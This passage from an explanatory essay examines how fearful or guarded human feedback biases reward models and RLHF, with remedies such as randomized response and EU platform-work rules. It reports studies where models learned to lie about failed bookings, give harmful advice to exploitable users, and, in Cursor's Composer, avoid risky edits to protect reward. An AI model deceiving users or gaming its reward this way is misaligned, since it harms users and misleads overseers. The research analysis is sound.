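Random flips can't reverse the majority preference unless they affect more than half of the answers, so the reward model still ranks B first, but with less confidence. Shading answers in one direction reverses the ranking as soon as it outweighs the true difference.

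More data can make the company almost certain of a false conclusion. With 50 guarded comparisons, the 95% interval for the share choosing A runs from about 49% to 76%, so B might still be ahead. With 5,000, the interval narrows to between 61% and 64%, which appears to rule B out. The reward model also fits the answers well. It learns a single score for each roster, $v + kg$, and the comparisons alone can't show how much of that score is caution.

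Shading can cancel out if people disagree about what the party in power wants. If half the couriers think the app rewards late shifts and the other half think it penalizes them just as strongly, 40% choose A, which is close to the honest figure. Some people may also exaggerate to steer the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which annotators overrode their own judgments to teach a model the norms they wanted it to have. Such exaggeration could offset some of the couriers' caution, but it would offset all of it only by luck.

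Most methods for training on human feedback don't consider people's motives for giving guarded answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even work on people with conflicting preferences assumes that they report their preferences truthfully.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, correct for bad labels by adding a similar term to the Bradley–Terry model and estimating it separately for each comparison. They assume the term is zero for nearly all comparisons, so that the few distorted answers stand out. They prove that, under this assumption, the reward model can be about as accurate as one trained on clean data. But part of their bound on the error is proportional to the share of distorted answers, and if that share stays at, say, one in five, collecting more answers doesn't shrink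 that part. If most couriers shade their answers, the honest answers are the outliers, and the method could correct those instead.

### How much concealment reverses a majority

A simple vote can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 60% of couriers object to a new pay policy and 40% support it. If more than one in six objectors claims to support it, fewer than 50% report an objection and the majority reverses. If 75% object, more than one in three objectors would have to claim support to reverse the majority.

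Reversing a 60–40 split takes a bias of 10 points. List experiments found a larger average bias than that in stated support for authoritarian governments, but a smaller one on most other topics. So guarded answers are most likely to reverse a majority when opinion is fairly evenly divided or people are very afraid.

Guarded answers can do harm even when they don't reverse the preference a reward model learns, because the model also learns how strong that preference is. Suppose 80% of couriers object to a policy and a quarter of them hide it, so that 60% report an objection. The company still learns that most couriers dislike the policy. But in the Bradley–Terry model, an 80–20 split gives a score difference of 1.39, and a 60–40 split gives only 0.41. If the software weighs couriers' objections against faster deliveries, the objections count for less than a third of what they should.

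### What reward models do with wrong labels

Random errors in the training comparisons do little harm to reward models, at least by the usual measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of them. Wu then measured accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the response people had preferred higher than the other, and the reward margin, meaning how much higher that score was on average.

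Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% by 2.5 points and swapping 30% by 4.5 points. The margin shrank much faster. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of the labels halved it in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one.

This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, since random errors shrink the differences between scores but mostly preserve their order. A developer who checked only accuracy would see little reason to worry. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses.

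Guarded answers could do more damage than the same number of random errors, because they cluster on close calls. If people shade their answers toward A by 1, the share choosing A rises from 38% to 62% when the true difference is −0.5, but only from 2% to 5% when it is −4. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after swapping the 30% with the largest margins and about 20% after swapping a random 30%.

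The accuracy test may also stop working. Wu left the test labels unchanged, but if a developer tests a reward model on answers from the same guarded couriers, the test labels will reflect their caution too. In the roster example, the test would favor a model that had learned this caution and ranks A first, because it would agree with 62% of the test answers, while a model that correctly ranks B first would agree with 38%.

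### Preferences that people barely hold

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences that go into this kind of data. Fifty people on the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although that response got the facts wrong.

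This effect, called choice blindness, suggests that many annotators have only weak preferences between responses, so even slight pressure could decide which one they pick. Fear of the client may affect an annotator's choice far more when she hardly cares about the answer than when she does.

But not everyone who let the swap pass had forgotten their choice. In about a third of these cases, people's written reasons fitted the response they had originally picked. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have worked it out only when asked, while others may have noticed and kept quiet, perhaps because they didn't want to contradict the people paying them, though Wu didn't test this. The task also differs from ordinary annotation, where people usually don't have to justify their choices.

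AI judges, which some developers use in place of people, can also be talked out of an answer. Wu told 13 language models that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched to the rejected response 91.4% of the time. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may switch less often.

### How training amplifies a small tilt

When a developer trains the main model, a small bias in the reward can become a large bias in the model's behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they define sycophancy as a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In theory, standard RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimizes, and rescales the probabilities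 to sum to one.

Suppose the roster model at first proposes A and B equally often. The formula gives these shares for A after training:

| Optimization strength $\beta$ | Trained on honest answers | Trained on shaded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

With shaded answers and strong optimization, the model almost always proposes a roster that most couriers don't want.

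Sycophancy and guarded feedback are easy to confuse because both produce undeserved approval. A sycophantic model pleases the person using it. If a courier wrongly believes that skipping breaks will raise her earnings and the app agrees, she may sincerely give it five stars. When feedback is guarded, the person is trying to please the model or the company behind it. If the app then gives her a roster without breaks, she may give it five stars because she is afraid to complain. In both cases, training makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that received five stars.

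Sycophancy is easier to correct than guarded approval, because anyone who knows the facts can check whether a response endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for such responses, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. A developer can't write a similar penalty for guarded approval, because a roster doesn't show whether the courier who praised it was afraid.

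Amplification isn't inevitable. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, wrote 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The rewards favored agreement on about 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. By the same logic, optimization would make good rosters more common wherever couriers' real preferences outweigh their caution. Optimization also changes little if the model almost never proposes the bad option to begin with.

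### When a system affects its own feedback

So far, the couriers' fear has stayed constant, but software that assigns shifts can also change it. Suppose a company tries several versions of its roster software and keeps the one with the best ratings. One version happens to give fewer shifts to couriers who complain. The couriers notice and stop complaining, so its ratings rise. Nobody set out to frighten them, but the company keeps that version because approval given out of fear looks the same in the data as any other approval.

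*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the problem for agents that learn what their goal should be while already pursuing it. The paper calls the learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can push what it expects to learn in one direction. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

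An agent can also do better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't ask. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent's goal would change only if it heard this from one of them. It learned to avoid both parents and go for the banker's money. It still gave each career a 50% chance of being the right one, so it valued this plan at 4.9. By the parents' standard, the result was worth −0.1, while going for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A company can rig its feedback in the same ways without frightening anyone, for example by surveying couriers just after a bonus or canceling the survey after a pay cut.

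Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if what the agent learns depends only on facts it can't change. One such process has the agent pursue the goal people would have given it if nobody had ever turned it on. For the roster software, that might mean the preferences couriers would report if it had no say over their shifts. But a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the company would have to settle in advance how the software learns what couriers want and would lose the chance to fix mistakes later.

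These agents know how their actions will affect their goals and plan accordingly. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the main model trains, so the loop can run only from one round of feedback to the next. The loop still doesn't require planning, as shown by the example of the company choosing between versions.

### When people's preferences really change

A system can also earn approval by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first time the system shows him one, it loses 100 points because he hates it. But seeing it also converts him, so the system gains 100 points for each one after that. After three rounds it is 100 points ahead, and if it is trained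 to maximize the total, converting Bob is the best policy.

Unlike the frightened courier's approval, Bob's later approval is sincere. If the company took away the app's power, she would go back to saying what she thinks, but Bob would go on asking for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on his current preferences may not help either, because he would confirm them.

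Insincere approval may become sincere over time. Wu cites experiments in which people defended an option they had not chosen, without noticing it had been swapped for their own choice, and later leaned toward it. A courier who praises late shifts every week might likewise talk herself into liking them, though unlike the people in those experiments, she would know she was pretending.

Whether a system benefits from influencing people also depends on how far ahead it optimizes. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can make slow manipulation worthwhile, as with Bob, but can also reveal its drawbacks. Clickbait raises engagement today and lowers it later, once users lose trust. Frightening couriers could have a similar effect if it raised this week's ratings but drove people to quit within months. Training software on weekly ratings would not account for those resignations. Carroll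 and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or risks making the system too cautious to be useful.

### Experiments with models that game their feedback

No one seems to have trained a system on feedback from people it could punish. The closest experiments let a model win approval by flattery or deception. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave the model poor ratings when it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling them that the booking had gone through.

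After harmful conversations were filtered out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. In a therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and gave them harmful advice, while giving good advice to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change. If fear works the same way, software might learn to pressure the few couriers who can't risk complaining, and the average courier would notice nothing. But other language models simulated the users in these experiments, and real people may be harder to fool.

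A milder case comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools and trains its Composer model on feedback from live use. According to Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

### Does the loop have to grow?

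It is tempting to conclude that every round of training makes people more afraid and their feedback less honest. Mathematical work on retraining shows that this doesn't have to happen. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models that influence the data on which developers train the next version. In the simplest case, the prediction for an option changes from one round to the next as follows:

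$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

Here $s$ is the part of people's response that doesn't depend on the model, $\beta$ is now how strongly the current model affects the next round's data, and $\delta$ is the developer's penalty on large predictions. If $\beta$ is positive, the loop settles whenever $\beta < 1 + \delta$, and the final prediction is $s/(1+\delta-\beta)$. With $s = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and no penalty, predictions that start from zero go 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2. With $\beta = 1.2$ they grow without limit, but a penalty of 0.5 makes them settle at about 3.3.

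The retraining loop can settle on the wrong answer. Suppose roster B has a stable value of $s = 2$ and its ratings don't depend on the software. Roster A has a stable value of only $s = 1$, but the more the software favors late shifts, the more couriers feel they have to praise them, so $\beta = 0.8$. With no penalty, A rises to 5 and overtakes B, which stays at 2. If $\beta$ were the same for both rosters, both would rise by the same factor and B would stay ahead. The stable value may not reflect couriers' honest opinions either. If they were already afraid of the company before it installed the software, their caution is part of $s$, and retraining preserves it.

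The real process may be less orderly than these equations. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies similar theory to repeated rounds of RLHF and finds that one condition for guaranteed convergence generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the trained model's behavior. Without that guarantee, the loop could settle or grow.

Once every courier gives every roster five stars, the ratings also contain no differences for a model to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang describes a similar "authoritarian data problem", in which citizens adapt to repression and leave less useful information in the data that a government uses to train AI. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that Yang tested this by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese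 social network Weibo with a social media company's own model of political sensitivity, and found that self-censorship and preference falsification seriously bias AI trained for censorship. Although the study used posts rather than ratings, it is evidence from real data that guarded behavior can damage a trained model, even for the party that people fear. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that more data, more computing power or better algorithms aren't enough to solve the problem.

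Data that the system doesn't affect can stop the loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick their favorites from a model's outputs while their tastes drift toward what it shows them. If the developer trains only on those picks, an output with a big enough head start eventually crowds out all the others. With enough independent data mixed in every round, the system ends up in the same place wherever it started.

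Where it ends up depends on that data, so the data must be honest as well as independent of the software. A second survey by the same company would be a poor source, because couriers would have the same reasons to be careful. Fear of the software would be less likely to distort answers from couriers who have already left, or records of how many leave. These would also help in the way tracking edits helped Cursor. If ratings rise after an update while more couriers quit, the company has a reason to doubt the ratings before it trains on them.

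## How to protect answers from the party in power

Sensitivity bias needs all four of the conditions that Blair and colleagues describe, so removing any one of them should let a courier answer honestly. Different remedies remove different conditions:

| What the courier believes | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company is listening | An independent organization asks | She expects the company to see the answers anyway |
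| The company can work out her answer | Anonymity, totals only, random flipping | Other details identify her |
| The company prefers one answer | Neutral wording | The preference is obvious |
| The wrong answer will cost her | Binding rules that keep answers out of decisions on pay and access | She can't prove that the company broke them |

None of these remedies works unless she knows about it and trusts it.

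### Asking through an independent organization

A university or a union can ask the questions and give the company only the totals. The Australian police officers reported more symptoms to a university than to their own force. But people may still answer with their employer in mind when an outsider calls. In the Bangladeshi garment factories, an independent institute made all the calls, and Boudreau and colleagues still found that hard garbling raised reports of harassment, so some workers had apparently been holding back from the institute too.

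A courier can't easily tell how independent the collector is. If the company pays for the survey and can ask for the individual answers later, she is right to be suspicious. It would be safer if the contract let the collector share only totals, and if the collector deleted names after checking that nobody had answered twice. If the company wants to train roster software on the answers, the collector could train the reward model and hand that over instead of the answers.

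### Why removing names is no longer enough

AI has made it cheap to identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to identify 338 users of the Hacker News forum by searching the web, working from profiles without names or links. They correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

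A delivery company would have a much easier task, because it has to pick a courier out of a few hundred people instead of the whole internet, and it already knows where and when each of them worked. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. A comment such as "I waited 40 minutes at the pizza place on Friday" gives the company one of these. The courier's writing style is another clue if the company has her old support messages to compare it with.

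Deleting obvious details gives people only limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 fictional interviews from public information about real people, and the best AI models named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. They then masked names in a sample of the interviews that models could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The people behind these interviews had publicized themselves on Reddit, which made them easier to find. When Wen and Li tried 1,250 real interviews published by the AI company Anthropic, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

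Ratings without comments reveal less, and the collector can also discard when each one arrived. But without comments, the company learns that couriers are unhappy and not why. Totals can reveal individual answers too. Suppose a manager sees weekly totals for a team of 12, and the number of dissatisfied couriers rises from two to three in the week a new courier joins. He will probably guess that the newcomer is the third.

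### Flipping answers at random

A survey can make each answer unreliable evidence about the person who gave it, instead of hiding who answered. Warner proposed this in *Randomized Response* (1965) because he doubted that interviewers could do much to win people's trust. He thought people would cooperate more if they had to reveal less. In his method, the respondent secretly spins a spinner that points to group A with a known probability and otherwise to group B, and reports only whether it points to her own group. He also gave an equivalent version in which she tells the truth with a known probability.

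Preference labels can use the second version. Suppose couriers choose between rosters A and B, and each courier's phone reverses her choice with probability 0.25 before sending it. If a share $\pi$ of couriers really choose A, the share of records that show A is

$$y = 0.75\pi + 0.25(1-\pi) = 0.25 + 0.5\pi$$

so the company can recover the true share with

$$\pi = \frac{y - 0.25}{0.5}$$

If 55% of the records show A, the true share is $(0.55 - 0.25)/0.5 = 60\%$.

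The company learns much less about any one courier. In this example, a manager who sees "B" next to a courier's name and concludes that she chose B would be wrong a third of the time. Privacy researchers measure this protection by how much a person's true answer can change the probability of any record. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) writes the limit on this change as a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With a flip probability of 0.25, the factor is 3, because a courier who chose A is three times as likely to be recorded as "A" as one who chose B.

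Flipping both answers at the same rate also gives the most precise estimate for a given level of this protection, according to *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026). Hard garbling changes only "no" to "yes", which suits questions about harassment because "yes" is the dangerous answer to give. When the question is about rosters, couriers may disagree about which answer is dangerous, so both answers need protection.

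A developer can train on the flipped labels directly. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) corrects the training formula for the known flip rate. At a rate of 0.25, the correction in effect counts each recorded A as 1.5 votes for A and each recorded B as −0.5 votes for A. If 55% of records show A, the average is $0.55 \times 1.5 - 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which is the true share for A. Without the correction, a Bradley–Terry model would learn a score difference of 0.20 between the rosters instead of 0.41.

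The flip has to happen before the answer leaves the courier's phone. If the company's server does it, the company has already received the true answer. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compares three ways of protecting survey answers used to train a model, all of which start from answers already collected. Such methods can keep a person's answer from leaking out of the trained model, but they don't protect her from whoever collected it.

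The company usually writes the app, so a courier has to trust that it really reverses her answer with probability 0.25. An outside auditor could check the code. The courier could also toss two coins herself and reverse her answer if both land heads, which has the same probability. She can see that the coins work, but if she is frightened she may ignore them and give the safe answer.

### When one person answers many times

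Flipping protects a single answer much better than it protects a long series of answers to the same question. Suppose a courier dislikes late shifts and says so every week for 20 weeks, with a fresh flip each time. On average, 15 of her 20 records will show her real view. Each record multiplies or divides the odds that she dislikes late shifts by 3, so a result of 15 against 5 multiplies them by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the company would be almost certain of her opinion.

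This is a serious problem for AI training, where one annotator may label thousands of pairs. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomized response loses much of its usefulness when it has to protect everything a person has said instead of one label. To keep the combined factor at 3 over just 20 answers, the phone would have to flip each answer with a probability of about 0.486. Each answer would then carry so little information that the company would need about 1,300 times as many answers as without flipping.

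The phone could instead flip her answer to a weekly question once and send the same result every week. That protects an opinion that doesn't change, but it also prevents the company from seeing when her opinion does change. For preference labels, it may be better to ask many couriers for a few comparisons each.

### What the noise costs

Flipping a quarter of the answers means the company needs about four times as many. In Warner's example, estimating a share near 50% with a typical error of 5 points takes about 100 people if they are asked directly and all tell the truth, and about 400 with flipping.

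Whether this is worth it depends on how much people would distort their answers to a direct question. The usual way to weigh that bias against random error is to combine them:

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{random error}^2}$$

List experiments are noisier still. With 1,000 people, the bias in direct answers has to exceed 5.6 points before a list experiment gives a smaller total error, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. The same calculation for random flipping gives lower thresholds:

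| Method, with 1,000 people | Typical random error | Pays if direct answers are biased by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.6 points | – |
| Flipping with probability 0.25 | 3.2 points | 2.7 points |
| List experiment | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |

These figures are based on a true share of about 50% and on people answering honestly once they have the protection. If they stay guarded, the company's estimate will be noisier and still biased.

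AI developers often collect enough comparisons that the noise from flipping matters little. In the earlier shading example, 38% of couriers really preferred roster A, but 5,000 guarded answers put the figure between 61 and 64%. If flipping made the couriers honest, 5,000 flipped answers would give a wider interval, about 35 to 41%, but would rank the rosters correctly.

### Hiding which answer the company prefers

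Neutral wording can help when the company's preference isn't obvious. For example, the company can show two rosters in random order without saying which one it uses now. A client who hires annotators can grade them only on questions with checkable answers, so the annotators have less reason to guess the client's opinions on the other questions.

A company can't use wording to hide that it would like its workers to be satisfied, but it can ask questions for which no answer looks disloyal. If a delivery app asks its couriers, "Which should we fix first, late payments or long waits at restaurants?", either answer is a criticism the company invited. The company would learn which problem couriers consider worse, but not whether they are satisfied overall.

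### Promises and designs

The last remedy is to make sure that a courier doesn't suffer for giving an unwelcome answer. A rule should stop the company from using her answer to decide *her* shifts, pay or access to the app. The rule also has to cover software that might learn by itself to penalize complaints. The company can still use the answers to make changes for everybody, such as new rosters if most couriers dislike late shifts.

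A promise to follow such a rule is weaker than a design that makes breaking it impossible, because the company's reasons can change after it has the answers. For example, it might promise in March never to look at individual ratings, then have to let 50 couriers go in September. The ratings would show who is unhappy and likely to quit anyway. A new owner might also feel less bound by the promise. A courier who foresees this in March won't be reassured, even if the manager who makes the promise is sincere. If the company receives only flipped answers, nobody can recover her true one in September.

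Anthropic's published interviews show that a promise not to attribute answers can mean less than it seems to. The AI interviewer's script for 1,000 participants from the general workforce included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic then released the transcripts with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined interviews with a separate group of 125 scientists, found 24 that discussed published work, and traced six of those to specific publications. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic didn't employ these participants, but some had criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

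A design protects only the answers people have already given. The company can later release a version of the app that stops flipping answers, so couriers also need someone outside the company who can check the app and penalize the company for cheating.

### Testing whether people hold back

A company or regulator can measure how guarded people are by randomly varying who receives their answers. For example, half of a delivery company's couriers could answer the company directly, while the other half answer an independent institute that passes on only totals. If 85% of the first group and 70% of the second say they are satisfied, the company's access to the answers has probably raised reported satisfaction by about 15 percentage points.

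With 500 couriers in each group, this test would detect a difference of about 9 percentage points four times out of five. Blair and colleagues calculate that comparing a list experiment with a direct question, also with 1,000 people, would detect a bias that reliably only if it were at least 16 points. The institute must actually receive the answers, because couriers who discover that it didn't won't believe the next promise. The survey should also include a question about who couriers think will see their answers. If many in the second group expect the company to see them, the test will understate the bias.

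Comparing direct questions with protected ones does not require a second organization, but the protected method can produce its own errors, such as the artificial deflation in the Russian list experiments. A question with a known answer helps detect these errors. For example, the company knows what share of its couriers worked last Sunday. If the protected method gets that figure wrong by 10 percentage points, a similar gap between direct and protected answers about satisfaction is weak evidence of fear.

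Resignations can also cast doubt on high ratings. Comparing ratings and resignations city by city is safer than linking each courier's rating to her later behavior, because the company would have to know who gave each rating to link them.

Quit rates are least informative about workers' satisfaction where the company has the most power. An unhappy courier who could easily find other work has less to fear and leaves, but one who depends on the app may stay and give it five stars, so low turnover can't show that high ratings are sincere.

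A developer can use a small protected sample to test a reward model trained on ordinary ratings. Checking the model against a few thousand flipped comparisons can show whether it has learned the couriers' caution. Test answers from the same unprotected survey would hide the problem, because those answers would reflect the same caution.

### Paying people to tell the truth

Some payment schemes reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If $x$ is the share of people who gave an answer and $\bar{y}$ is the average predicted share (a geometric average), this part of the score is

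$$\ln\frac{x}{\bar{y}}$$

Suppose couriers predict on average that 25% of them will say they are dissatisfied, and 40% do. Each courier who says so scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$. The other 60% say they are satisfied, against a predicted 75%, so they each score $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

In theory, people earn more by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A dissatisfied courier tends to think dissatisfaction is more widespread than her colleagues do, so she expects her true answer to be more common than they predict. Peer prediction schemes use a similar idea, but pay each person according to how well her answer predicts another person's answer.

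These schemes work poorly when people fear the payer. To pay a courier for her answer, the company has to know what she said, so the payment makes her easier to trace. The payment also has to outweigh what she expects to lose. If she thinks a complaint has a 5% chance of costing her €400 worth of shifts, her expected loss is €20, and a €2 bonus won't change her mind.

The theory also assumes that she expects other people to answer honestly. If she thinks everyone else will say "satisfied" out of caution, a scheme that rewards her for predicting a colleague's answer gives her another reason to say it too.

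An independent institute could run the payments without telling the company who earned what. But that arrangement would remove much of the danger on its own, and the payments would mainly encourage people to think before they answer. Payments are better suited to annotators who don't care which chatbot answer wins than to couriers who are afraid to complain.

Asking couriers what their colleagues think can be useful even without a payment. A courier can answer "How many couriers in your city are unhappy with the app?" without stating her own view, though a high number may still look like criticism.

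### The Platform Work Directive in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a binding rule for couriers. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write it into national law, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

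About half of the remaining countries were still debating laws. The European Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, couriers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Those couriers still have any rights that existing labor and data protection laws give them.

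Several of its articles are relevant to candor. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. If a courier tells the app that she feels exhausted and anxious, the software that assigns shifts shouldn't use it. Article 9 requires platforms to explain the main factors in automated decisions and how a worker's data affect those decisions, so a courier should be able to find out whether her survey answers influence them.

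Article 20 requires platforms to let workers contact each other and their representatives privately, and bars platforms from reading the messages. A union could use such a channel to run its own survey. Article 22 requires member states to protect workers from adverse treatment after they complain to the platform. If a dismissed worker shows facts that suggest retaliation for using these rights, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove it had another reason.

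These rules protect an ordinary rating less clearly. Two stars for "how we assign work" may count as neither a complaint nor data about an emotional state. A courier who gets slightly fewer orders after giving a bad rating would also struggle to show why, and the rule that shifts the burden of proof covers only dismissal and similar measures. Regulators can fine platforms that break the data rules in Articles 7 to 11 up to the maximum in EU data protection law, but the directive lets each country set the penalties for retaliation.

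### Limits on reading emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban helps a worker keep her feelings private, for example when she tells an AI interviewer that she is fine and the software tries to detect from her voice that she isn't. According to the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban also covers job applicants and self-employed workers.

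The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm, so it doesn't cover the analysis of written text. A company's chatbot could therefore apparently infer that a courier is miserable from the words she types, but not from her typing rhythm. In countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive, Article 7 should protect platform workers from this kind of text analysis too, since it covers any personal data about their emotional state.

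The AI Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but under the guidelines an employer can't use them to monitor general stress or detect burnout. The guidelines do allow a call center to use emotion recognition to train its staff, as long as the results never reach human resources or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The same separation between feedback and decisions would protect a courier's ratings, and it would be just as hard for her to check.

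Neither law prevents an employer from asking workers how they feel. The directive also covers only platform work done in the EU, so it should help people there who label data through a platform, but not annotators in Venezuela or a benefit claimant whom an agency asks to rate its decision.
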